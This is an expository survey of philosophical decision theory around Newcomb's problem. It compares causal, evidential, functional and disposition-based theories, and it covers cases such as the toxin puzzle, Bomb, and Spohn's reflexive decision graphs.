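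In 1993 Gauthier retreated to the view that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than she would have been had she never committed herself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case of Derek Parfit's that this view handles well. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing more by paying, but even after paying she is far better off than if she had never committed herself. The view does, however, rule out carrying out some threats. Suppose a man commits himself to exposing any blackmailer, although the exposure would ruin him too. If someone blackmails him anyway, carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so on Gauthier's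 later view he should pay. Greene objects that an agent who gives way loses the benefit of being known to resist.

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* keeps the original idea and tries to repair Gauthier's formulation. Fisher evaluates dispositions from a "critical point", which in Newcomb's problem comes before the chooser meets the predictor. He doesn't think intuitions about cases favour either his theory or CDT. He argues that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. For ordinary predictors, the critical point fills the gap in Gauthier's rule. It is less clear where to put it if the predictor gathered its evidence before the chooser was born, since she had no dispositions then.

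### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the decision as the output of an abstract computation, which has no date, so he does not have to pick a moment. Both the chooser's brain and any sufficiently accurate model of her carry out this computation, no matter when the predictor built the model.

Yudkowsky begins from a question that Nozick put to one-boxers. Why do they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in medical cases that look the same? In Yudkowsky's medical case, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection:

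| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk either way, but it is bad news, because it is a sign of the gene. EDT in its simple form therefore tells people not to chew. (Some of its defenders disagree, on the ground that the urge to chew would already have given the news.)

Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's Problem from the chewing-gum problem by asking what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. She would commit to taking one box, but she would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because that couldn't change her genes. Timeless decision theory accordingly recommends taking one box and chewing gum. A two-boxer can accept that the test shows a structural difference between the problems, since the difference concerns what someone could bring about before the examination,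 and she is choosing after it.

### Functional decision theory step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares developed this idea into functional decision theory (FDT), which Levinstein and Soares also defend in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). An agent who follows FDT asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. The function takes her beliefs, goals and situation as inputs and outputs an act.

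The theory relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, even though neither influences the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other in this way, because making one a different colour would not have changed the other.

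In Newcomb's problem, the relevant graph is this:

```
            Output of the procedure
               /             \
              v               v
         Prediction          Act
              \               /
               v             v
                   Payoff
```

Let f be the chooser's decision function and x her situation, so that f(x) is the output at the top. Suppose the predictor has a model of her that gets f(x) right 99 times in 100. She works through the problem as follows:

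1. She supposes that f(x) is "one box". Then she takes one box, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the model also gave "one box" and the million is there. This is worth $990,000.
2. She supposes that f(x) is "both boxes". Then she takes both, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the predictor left the opaque box empty. This is worth $11,000.
3. She takes one box, because the first supposition has the better result.

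CDT instead supposes a change in the act alone, which cuts the graph's arrow into the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. EDT treats the act as evidence about the output, and so about the prediction. It gives the same two figures as FDT here, but the two theories differ in the gum case. The gene doesn't compute f, so an agent who follows FDT gives it the same probability, g, whether she supposes that she chews or that she doesn't. Her risk of death is then 0.08 + 0.81g if she chews and 0.11 + 0.88g if she doesn't, so she chews.

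FDT agrees with CDT that the act has no causal influence on the prediction, but it doesn't treat the two as independent. It compares the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, and it lets the prediction vary with the output because both the act and the prediction depend on it.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

If f(x) is "one box", that is a mathematical truth. As Topper (2020) notes in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, the agent is therefore asking what would happen if f(x) were c, when f(x) is b and couldn't have been anything else. Lewis's small miracles don't solve this problem, because if a stray neuron makes her take both boxes, she has failed to carry out her procedure, and the procedure's output is still the same.

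FDT therefore needs a way to suppose a mathematical falsehood that changes the act and the prediction but leaves the rest of mathematics and the world unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call this lack FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also think about how others' predictions depend on them.

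In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the way mathematicians reason from false suppositions counts against FDT. They accept whatever they can derive from the supposition, and often stop only when they reach a contradiction. By that standard, if f(x) were "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. An agent who avoids this contradiction by refusing to draw some consequences no longer has coherent probabilities. Schwarz also asks whether the function's other outputs would change. If they would, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

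He suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which could be true or false without contradicting arithmetic. This change would also bring the theory much closer to Gauthier's and Fisher's.

The philosopher William MacAskill adds, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that it is often unclear what depends on a decision procedure's output. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. It runs no model of the chooser, so FDT seems to treat its forecast as a correlation and recommend two boxes. Some predictors will fall between this one and a full simulation, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny change in the mechanism could reverse the right choice. He also doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system runs. A foreign calculator might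 put a minus sign before every answer where ours has none, and omit it where ours has one. Whether it does the same calculation as ours depends on whether the minus sign means "positive" there.

Despite these objections, FDT's verdict is clear enough when the predictor has copied the agent's program. But the objections show that whether FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works, which the usual story doesn't specify.

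### Separating logical dependence from updatelessness

FDT usually combines logical dependence with updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two by adding a variable to the causal graph for the agent's *decision rule*, the mechanism that determines her act from what she observes. The result is called a *mechanised* causal graph. An updateless agent intervenes on the rule and doesn't condition on her observations. She counts as logical or merely causal depending on what she thinks the intervention would change.

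In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs compiled from the same source code, the better choice depends on what an intervention on one program's rule changes. Defecting has the higher payoff if the intervention changes only that physical program and leaves its twin as it was, but cooperating does better if it changes the code's output wherever the code runs, including in the twin. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's rule already causally influences the predictor, and the result depends instead on whether she conditions on the million she can see.

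| Theory | Opaque box | Visible boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues think it is unclear how anyone could learn the logical effects that FDT relies on. One could in principle learn the effects of an act or a physical rule by assigning it at random to similar agents and recording what happened, but nobody can yet say what experiment would reveal the effects of changing a computation's output. They suggest that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations, may be an adequate substitute.

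### Why one-boxers are rich

The main argument for all these theories is that their followers do well. Even two-boxers expect one-boxers to end up richer. Gibbard and Harper gave this challenge to two-boxers its usual form: "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

Their answer was that the predictor rewards predicted irrationality, so naturally irrational people end up with the money. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that a causal decision theorist can describe the result without contradicting herself. Greene objects to reading the answer as a claim that the predictor rewards irrationality itself, since it pays people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a game could reward a bad theory. If a predictor paid only people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, their wealth would be no argument for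 choosing alphabetically. But that predictor would be rewarding a particular way of deciding, which Newcomb's predictor doesn't do because it pays according to what it expects the agent to choose.

A better reply for the two-boxer is that followers of EDT, the theory usually opposed to hers, don't consistently end up richer than followers of CDT. They do equally badly when the contents of the boxes are visible, and they do worse in Arntzenius's baseball bets, losing $7 on average while followers of CDT win $7. Cases where EDT does worse are hard to construct, because simply attaching a penalty to whatever EDT recommends lowers that option's expected value, and EDT then recommends something else. Arntzenius avoids this problem by having the predictor announce the result of each bet before the bettor places it.

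Meacham concludes that the argument can't support EDT over CDT. One could respond by ignoring wealth altogether or by finding both theories unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky and Soares do the latter and propose FDT instead. An agent who follows FDT takes one box, leaves the $1,000 even when both boxes are transparent, and chews the gum.

### Success as a standard

Greene tries to say what "doing well" means by treating each decision problem as an imaginary experiment. The experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever that thing doesn't influence, and records the average result. If she varies the act, the contents of the box stay fixed and two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead. If she varies the decision theory, the experiment has to start when the agent could first have adopted the theory. An accurate predictor then responds to the theory, and agents whose theory recommends one box end up richer.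 On this view, the two sides disagree about what the experiment should vary and needn't disagree about expected utility.

Greene sets three conditions for a proper test of an ideal decision theory. The agents' beliefs must be accurate, they must have unlimited capacity to calculate, and the rewards must not depend on which theory they hold as such. Without the last condition, a demon who kills causal decision theorists would refute their theory. Greene compares this to condemning a flu treatment because someone poisoned all the patients who received it. He doubts that any theory would win every test that meets the conditions. He also thinks the result doesn't measure an agent's theory if the predictor acted before she was born, because adopting the theory couldn't have influenced the forecast.

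Sjölander turns a similar idea into a formula. A policymaker could promote one decision theory throughout a population, say through education, and wants to know which would bring the highest average utility. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows theory d, the average payoff is

E(U(d)) = x × P(two-boxing under d) + z × (1 − P(two-boxing forecast under d))

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, so the first term is x. Under EDT, if the predictor is accurate enough, everyone takes one box and the first term is zero. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. CDT then has the higher average when

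Δ < x/z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so the policymaker should promote CDT only if teaching it would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The predictor's past accuracy doesn't determine Δ, which also depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. If it reads people's eye movements or brain activity, and these reflect how they decide, its forecasts might remain 99 per cent accurate after the change. Δ is then 0.98, and EDT yields an average of $990,000, against $11,000 for CDT. If the predictor instead uses age, sex and schooling, which happened to correlate with one-boxing in the old population, teaching people a new theory changes none of these. Δ is then zero, and CDT yields $1,000 more than EDT. Since the predictor's past record could be the same in both cases, the wealth of past one-boxers doesn't by itself show that adopting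 their theory would make anyone rich.

Sjölander's measure addresses the policymaker's question, but someone already standing before the boxes may have a different question. That person can't change what the population learned, and the prediction about them has already been made. Still, the measure is useful because it requires one-boxers to specify which causal link their argument relies on.

### Newcomb's Revenge

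Schwarz describes a game, Newcomb's Revenge, in which people disposed to take one box in the original Newcomb problem do worse. There are two boxes, with $1,000 in the transparent one. The demon has worked out what the player would do in the original problem. It has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there, and nothing if she would take one. Everyone, including a follower of FDT, should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People disposed to take one box in the original problem then leave with $1,000, while those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000.

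If both demons are infallible and a person will meet one of them, the one-boxing disposition is better only if the probability of meeting Newcomb's demon is above 0.50025. Schwarz sees no reason to think the person is more likely to meet one demon than the other, so he thinks we can't say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

Defenders of FDT might exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", and in Newcomb's Revenge it depends on what she would do in a different dilemma. Schwarz replies that each demon favours one disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion does distinguish the games, since Newcomb's predictor forecasts the same choice it rewards. Even so, someone deciding what kind of person to be has to consider every situation she may face,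 including the unfair ones, so a theory that wins only in fair problems might not be the best one to have.

A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that games like Newcomb's are in fact much more common. People constantly trust those they judge trustworthy, and hardly anyone rewards a disposition to abuse that trust. This is plausible and is the right sort of evidence for the claim. Schwarz answers that it may support changing what agents want instead of how they decide. If each twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, CDT tells them both to stay silent. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will tend to leave him alone.

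### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known case, the chooser must take one of two open boxes, so she knows what each contains. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it expected her to take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it wrote in a note that it expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

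Under both CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left, because if her procedure were to output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have output "Left" too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his minimal requirement that someone who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility.

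Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that the story doesn't specify what the simulated chooser sees. If she sees no bomb, she will naturally take Left. A real chooser who sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor has made its rare mistake, and even an updateless theory recommends Right. MacAskill's result requires the predictor to forecast what she would do on seeing the bomb, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* states the case that way.

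On that version, suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing B dollars. A policy of taking Left even when the bomb is there has an expected cost of B × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, because the bomb is there only if the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right when the bomb is there costs almost exactly $100. So Left is the better policy unless B is more than 10²⁶. Abram Demski defends taking Left in these terms. He argues that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a theory by how it does across all the cases that process produces. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the predictor and the agent depend on the same procedure.

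The calculation is right, but the chooser knows that she is in the one case in a trillion trillion. She burns, and the $100 savings go to versions of her that don't exist. One can accept that she would have been wise to adopt the policy and still think it mad to carry it out now.

The objection applies only to FDT's updatelessness, not to its use of logical dependence. In a version of FDT with updating, the agent takes account of the bomb she can see and pays the $100, but she still takes one box when the box is opaque. Schwarz's Procreation case also depends on updatelessness. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which it can do only by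 disregarding his knowledge that he already exists. Someone who rejects these two verdicts can keep logical dependence and give up updatelessness, but would then lose the million when the contents of the boxes are visible.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had already committed. They add that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, and that it would be odd if the parent had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her. MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world the daughter will live in. For example, he would hope she followed any other theory if people there burned followers of FDT at the stake.

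He prefers to evaluate acts and dispositions separately, each by its own causal effects. On this *global* form of CDT, the right disposition may be to take one box, while the right act is still to take both. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, since only the disposition to take one box is rational, not the act of taking it.

The forum post *desirable dispositions and rational actions* quotes a one-boxer's answer to this kind of separation. In that answer, Rachel, who took both boxes, envies only Irene's choice, which was open to her as well, and not Irene's genes or way of reasoning. But if Rachel had made Irene's choice with the boxes she actually faced, she would probably have gone home with nothing. She has reason to envy Irene's full box, but counting that as part of Irene's choice assumes that a different choice by Rachel would have meant a different forecast.

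Gauthier's principle doesn't follow from the fact that a disposition to one-box is profitable. A billionaire might reward everyone who is disposed to believe that the sky is green, and it could be sensible to acquire that disposition, but the belief would still be false. FDT has a stronger case than this comparison suggests. An agent who follows it regards the output of her decision procedure as the thing she is now choosing, and by that standard one-boxing has the better result, so she isn't acting against her better judgement because of a disposition she acquired earlier. A causal decision theorist can accept all the payoffs and still hold that the agent chooses only her act.

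## Treating the decision as a process that begins before the prediction

An act usually carries out a decision, and people often decide long before they act. If a chooser made up her mind before the predictor examined her, her decision could have caused both the forecast and her later act. Some philosophers argue that Newcomb's problem has this structure, and that causal decision theory favours taking only one box if we apply it to the decision instead of the act.

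### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, separates intending to do something from doing it. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars that morning, hours before you would drink it. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money.

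A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, and it seems that you needn't even get ill. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You can work this out tonight, and if you know that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to.

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) uses a version of the toxin puzzle in which a scientist reads your intention with a "cerebroscope". You win $10,000 if the reading shows that you intend to drink a toxin that would make you sick for a few hours. The reading corresponds to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, and drinking corresponds to taking one box. The puzzle is clearer than Newcomb's in one respect, because you hear about the offer before the reading and could make up your mind in time to affect it.

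Spohn had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976. He used to accept the standard explanation that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find it "self-pitying". He now thinks a causal decision theorist should drink the toxin and take one box.

### Spohn's decision nodes

Spohn's diagrams contain three kinds of node. An *action node* represents something the agent controls directly, such as whether she drinks. An *occurrence node* represents something she can influence only indirectly, if at all, such as the scientist's reading. A *decision node* represents the whole state of mind that causes an act, made up of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. Spohn complains that most of the literature uses "decision" for both the state of mind and the act.

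An ordinary decision graph has only action and occurrence nodes, and no arrows lead into the actions, because the agent chooses them. Anything an act doesn't cause therefore has the same probability whichever act she considers, so taking both boxes comes out better on an ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem.

A *reflexive* graph adds the decision nodes. Each act then has a decision as its only direct cause, but a decision can have effects besides the act. Spohn thinks such side effects are common, since people learn about each other's intentions from faces and gestures as well as from actions. He says his argument "stands and falls with" the possibility of these side effects.

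There are two ways to draw a reflexive graph of the toxin puzzle. In the late-decision graph, you decide at noon, with the glass in front of you. The scientist has already taken the reading, so your decision can't affect it, and you should decide not to drink. In the early-decision graph, you decide before midnight, and your decision causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink then brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither, so you should decide to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering.

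Spohn thinks the early-decision graph is correct because the scientist asked you to be decided by midnight. Being decided, in his sense, includes refusing to reopen the question. He considers a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, just as sincerely, no longer wants to. An observer can say that she decided twice. But he argues that nobody can expect to decide twice about their own future act, because anyone who expects to settle the matter later hasn't settled it now. His graphs represent the agent's own view of the situation, so they contain only one decision for each act.

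This account depends heavily on the agent refusing to reconsider. A causal decision theorist who reconsidered at noon would not drink, since drinking could no longer bring her any money. Spohn's agent drinks because she doesn't reconsider, which takes the kind of willpower that Meacham distinguished from having an extra option to bind oneself.

### Removing the decision node

Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same treatment. In his early-decision graph, the chooser's decision causes both the prediction and the act. He then shows what remains if we leave the decision out of the picture:

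1. He deletes the decision node. The prediction and the act are still correlated, so he draws an arrow between them to represent the common cause they have lost.
2. He cuts every arrow that leads into the act, as in any ordinary decision graph.

An arrow normally runs from the earlier event to the later one, so here it would run from the prediction to the act. But step 2 would remove that arrow, and nothing in the graph would then reflect the common cause. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow runs from the act to the prediction, although the prediction happened first.

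```
  With the decision              After removing it

      Decision
      /      \
     v        v
Prediction   Act               Prediction <---- Act
     \        /                      \          /
      v      v                        v        v
       Payoff                          Payoff
```

He calls the result a "shadow arrow". It doesn't represent backward causation, and it is there only because the decision caused both things.

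The direction of this arrow determines which act has the higher expected value in the smaller graph. Suppose that half of all choosers decide on one box, that everyone carries out her decision, and that the predictor detects 99 per cent of decisions of each kind. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the act, step 2 would cut it. The probability of the million would then be 0.5 for both acts, and two-boxing would be worth $501,000 against $500,000 for one-boxing. With the arrow running from the act to the prediction, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

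Spohn can answer the objection that stipulating the direction is a trick by pointing to the larger graph, where all the arrows are ordinary causal ones. If the decision comes before the prediction, deciding to take one box helps cause the million to be in it, and every causal decision theorist should welcome that. The smaller graph only preserves this result.

The larger graph has the same shape as the one for functional decision theory, but its top node is a decision instead of the output of a computation. Spohn's version is less mysterious, because a decision is an event in someone's mind and could have gone differently without any change to mathematics. But a decision happens at a particular time, so his argument works only if the decision came before the prediction.

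### Eells's screening-off argument

The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a reflexive graph of Newcomb's problem in 1982 and reached the opposite conclusion. In his graph, some unidentified common cause influences both the prediction and the chooser's decision, which then causes her act. The common cause can affect a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires. Eells argued that if she knows what these are, her knowledge *screens off* the prediction from the act, meaning that performing the act gives her no further information about the common cause or about what is in the box.

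Suppose she knows her own beliefs and desires. She also knows that, among people who share them, the predictor forecast one-boxing for 1 per cent of those who took one box and 1 per cent of those who took both. The expected value under EDT is then $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If both figures are 99 per cent, the values are $990,000 and $991,000. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either case, so EDT and CDT both recommend it.

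In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains that such self-knowledge acts as a "tickle". If your little finger tickled whenever the million was in the box, you could notice the tickle before choosing, and you would learn nothing more about the box from your choice. Eells's *metatickle* is the chooser's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he thought any sophisticated decision maker would have.

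Neal objects that a common cause could also affect which decision rule people follow. Eells had ruled this out, arguing that rational people follow the correct rule whether or not the common cause is present. Neal replies that people who try hard to be rational have disagreed about the correct rule for decades, which means many of them must be mistaken. Even if everyone facing Newcomb's problem had the same desires and the same beliefs about the game, the predictor could still detect how each person reasons. In that case, knowing one's beliefs and desires wouldn't screen off the prediction.

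Self-knowledge doesn't have the same effect in Spohn's graph. His chooser also knows her own state of mind, and once she knows what she has decided, she learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. But she is choosing what to decide, and her decision is a cause of the prediction. Spohn therefore leaves her knowledge of her decision out of the probabilities she uses to make it.

### Three stories about smoking

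Spohn illustrates the difference with three stories. In the true one, smoking causes lung cancer, so people shouldn't smoke. In the second, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire should smoke, because abstaining wouldn't change her genes. This story has the structure of Eells's graph.

In the third story, smoking is again harmless, but the desire to smoke causes lung cancer. Spohn thinks a person who knows this shouldn't smoke or even want to. The story has the same structure as his early-decision graph, with the desire in place of the decision and cancer in place of the empty box.

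He uses the stories to show that he is still a causal decision theorist. He denies that people should generally avoid acts that are bad news, so he wouldn't tell someone with the gene to give up smoking. In his view, a correlation between an act and an earlier event matters only if the agent's decision causes both.

The third story, however, gives Spohn less support than he needs. Suppose the desire to smoke raises a person's risk of lung cancer from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, and smoking adds nothing to it. She has an excellent reason not to acquire the desire. But if she already has it, her risk is 20 per cent whether she smokes or not, and abstaining only deprives her of a pleasure. Spohn answers that a rational person who knew the facts wouldn't have the desire. That may be so, but it doesn't help a smoker who learns the facts after acquiring the desire. She is in the same position as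 someone who first hears about Newcomb's game when the boxes are ready.

### Deciding before hearing about the game

Spohn admits that this timing is a difficulty. He answers that the chooser may start deliberating only when she reaches the boxes, but have been committed to one box all along by being rational. Deliberating lets her discover the commitment. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered the question. He supposes that the predictor observed her consistent rationality and drew the right conclusion. He concedes that being committed without having reflected "sounds strange", and that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of his account of the toxin puzzle.

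People sometimes find, on reflection, that they had already made up their minds, but having a ready answer to a question is not the same as having made a decision. If the predictor observed only a tendency to reason towards one box, then the common cause is a disposition, and Spohn's position is close to Fisher's. Spohn's advice also comes too late for a chooser who discovers, while deliberating, that she was committed to two boxes all along, because she can't go back and decide differently before the examination.

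The argument also requires a predictor that responds to the decision itself. Neal imagines drawing choosers from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor might be right 80 per cent of the time by looking at church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, because some of these happen to correlate with how people think about the problem. That accuracy is easily enough for EDT and CDT to give different recommendations. But the chooser's decision doesn't affect the library records the predictor has already consulted. This is like the story about the gene, so by Spohn's own principle she should take both boxes.

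### The golf swing

Hoefer and colleagues agree with Spohn's conclusion but propose what they call a friendly amendment, to avoid saying that the chooser decided before she had thought about the matter. They argue that a decision is a process that takes time, and that in Newcomb's problem it lasts from the interview until the final choice. The common cause is the first stage. The chooser's rationality connects the stages, because each must cohere with her other beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning. Such coherence often makes people predictable. For example, someone with left-wing views is likely to support gun registration.

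They explain the idea with a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, but slow-motion film shows that the ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, so the follow-through can't affect the ball. It still matters because a golfer can't perform the two halves of a swing separately. If she isn't going to follow through, she won't strike the ball properly.

A golfer with an injured shoulder might reason by dominance that, whether she has hit the ball well or badly, following through can't improve the shot and stopping the swing will spare her shoulder. She therefore plans to stop as soon as the ball has gone, and as a result she hits one bad shot after another. Hoefer and colleagues think two-boxers make the same mistake when they treat the final choice as independent of the interview.

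The golfer does make a mistake, but CDT wouldn't lead her to make it. She forms her plan before she hits the ball, and the plan affects how she hits it. If she compares the causal effects of the two plans, she will choose to follow through, just as a causal decision theorist would commit to taking one box before the examination. To match the choice at the boxes, the golfer would have to first consider whether to follow through when the ball was already in the air. Suppose a doctor shouts at that moment that her shoulder is about to tear. If she can stop, she should, because stopping won't change where the ball lands.

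The two halves of a golf swing seem inseparable because a real golfer couldn't react quickly enough to change the second half. A Newcomb player, however, can think for as long as she likes between the forecast and her choice. The analogy therefore assumes what Hoefer and colleagues need to prove, namely that rationality ties the player's later thoughts to her earlier ones as tightly as anatomy ties together the parts of a swing.

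Hoefer and colleagues could cite the predictor's success as evidence of such a tie, but it is evidence only that the later stages are correlated with the earlier ones, which a two-boxer accepts. A later stage doesn't cause whatever an earlier stage caused. Hoefer and colleagues grant that the final choice neither puts the million in the box nor makes the player into the sort of person who gets it. They think the choice reveals what sort of person she is, and that it is rational to commit to one box at the outset and then carry out the commitment. A causal decision theorist agrees that she should make the commitment but thinks she should then take both boxes.

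The amendment also gives up the assumption that the early decision settles the act. Spohn's argument needs this assumption, because it lets the chooser settle both the act and, very probably, the prediction by making one decision. On the amended view, she may change her mind several times after the interview. By the time she stands at the boxes, the first stage is over, and she controls a later stage that the first stage helped to cause. The first stage is then a common cause of the prediction and, through the later stages, of the act, as in Eells's graph.

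The problem is worse if the predictor acted in the remote past. Hoefer and colleagues say that the predictor must still have detected a causal chain leading to the final choice, although only the end of this chain is in the player's mind. But then the common cause isn't a stage of her decision, and she has no more control over it than over her genes.

### Switching at the last moment

A player who accepts all this might try to exploit it. Hoefer and colleagues describe a "second-guessing one-boxer", who first convinces herself that she will take one box. When the time comes to choose, she reasons that if she was convinced, the predictor must have been convinced too, so the million must be there. She then takes both boxes.

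Hoefer and colleagues answer that this strategy, like any other, leaves signs the predictor can detect. The predictor forecasts what players finally do, whatever they believed about themselves beforehand, so it would be right 99 per cent of the time even if everyone tried the strategy. A player who switches to two boxes at the last minute will therefore usually find the opaque box empty. Hoefer and colleagues conclude that she should take one box and trust that the predictor foresaw it.

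The trick therefore fails as a plan, since someone who adopts it before the interview can expect about $11,000, the same as any other two-boxer. But this doesn't show that the player loses money by switching, because the dominance argument applies to her as it does to any other player at the boxes. Hoefer and colleagues are right that nobody has a reliable way of getting $1,001,000, but two-boxers don't claim to have one.

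Hoefer and colleagues also offer a variation meant to make two-boxers less confident. Players may take $1,000,000 from box A and leave, or they may first take $1,000 from box B and then open box A. The lid of box B is connected to a mechanism, set in advance, that 99 per cent of the time opens a trap door and drops the million out of reach. They suspect that few two-boxers would take the $1,000, and they think the real Newcomb problem is much closer to this game than two-boxers admit.

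Two-boxers should leave the $1,000 alone here, but for a causal reason. Let s be the probability that the mechanism will open the trap door if the player lifts the lid. Going straight to box A is worth $1,000,000, and lifting the lid first is worth $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000. CDT therefore recommends leaving the lid shut whenever s is above 0.001. In this game the million is there until the player lifts the lid, and lifting it makes the money fall. The game would match Newcomb's problem only if the trap door opened before the player touched anything, and then leaving the lid shut would save nothing.

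### Reconsidering after the prediction

Neal's objection to both accounts is that people can reconsider a view they hold and reach a quite different conclusion. As he states the problem, the player has ample time to think after the prediction and is free to change her mind. He means "free" in the everyday sense, which doesn't require her choice to be undetermined.

Spohn defines being decided so strictly that someone who reconsiders hadn't really decided. His argument therefore applies only to people who never reconsider, and a player can't be sure that she is one of them until she has finished thinking. Hoefer and colleagues can instead say that reconsidering is part of the decision process, and that the predictor saw signs beforehand that it would happen.

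Suppose a player leans towards taking one box until, sitting in front of the boxes, she thinks of a new argument for taking two. A good predictor might have foreseen this from her education or her fondness for puzzles. So the predictor can be accurate even if she changes her mind, and Neal's objection doesn't show that it would fail. But her education would then be the common cause of the forecast and her choice, and she would still have discovered the argument after the forecast was made. Neither account lets her influence the forecast through her response to the argument now.

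In the toxin puzzle, by contrast, you know about the offer before midnight. If you can decide to drink and stick to that decision, deciding causes you to get the money. Spohn's argument is therefore much stronger there. In Newcomb's problem, it is strong only for someone who learned the rules and decided before the examination.

### Deliberation that breaks the correlation

Eells's argument leads to two-boxing if the chooser's self-knowledge removes the correlation between her act and the prediction. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, had a similar idea. Both assumed that the correlation would be gone by the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms tested this assumption by modelling the deliberation.

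Let a be the chooser's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and b her probability that it is there if she takes both. The difference between the evidential values of the two acts is

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = (a − b) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing is therefore better as long as the gap between a and b is more than 0.001. In Skyrms's model, the chooser becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher value. If a and b never change, she almost always ends up taking one box. To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the chooser becomes certain of either act.

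Suppose p is her probability of taking both boxes and the gap is 3.92 × p × (1 − p). When she is evenly undecided, the gap is 0.98, and she starts to lean towards one box. The gap narrows as she becomes surer of taking one box. When p is about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have the same value. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again, so she remains more than 99.9 per cent sure that she will take one box but never becomes certain. She ends up certain of taking two boxes only if she was almost certain of it to begin with. Eells replied with a model in which the urgency of acting pushes her out of indecision, but Huttegger thinks this amounts to a new decision theory, since a person's haste isn't part of her preferences.

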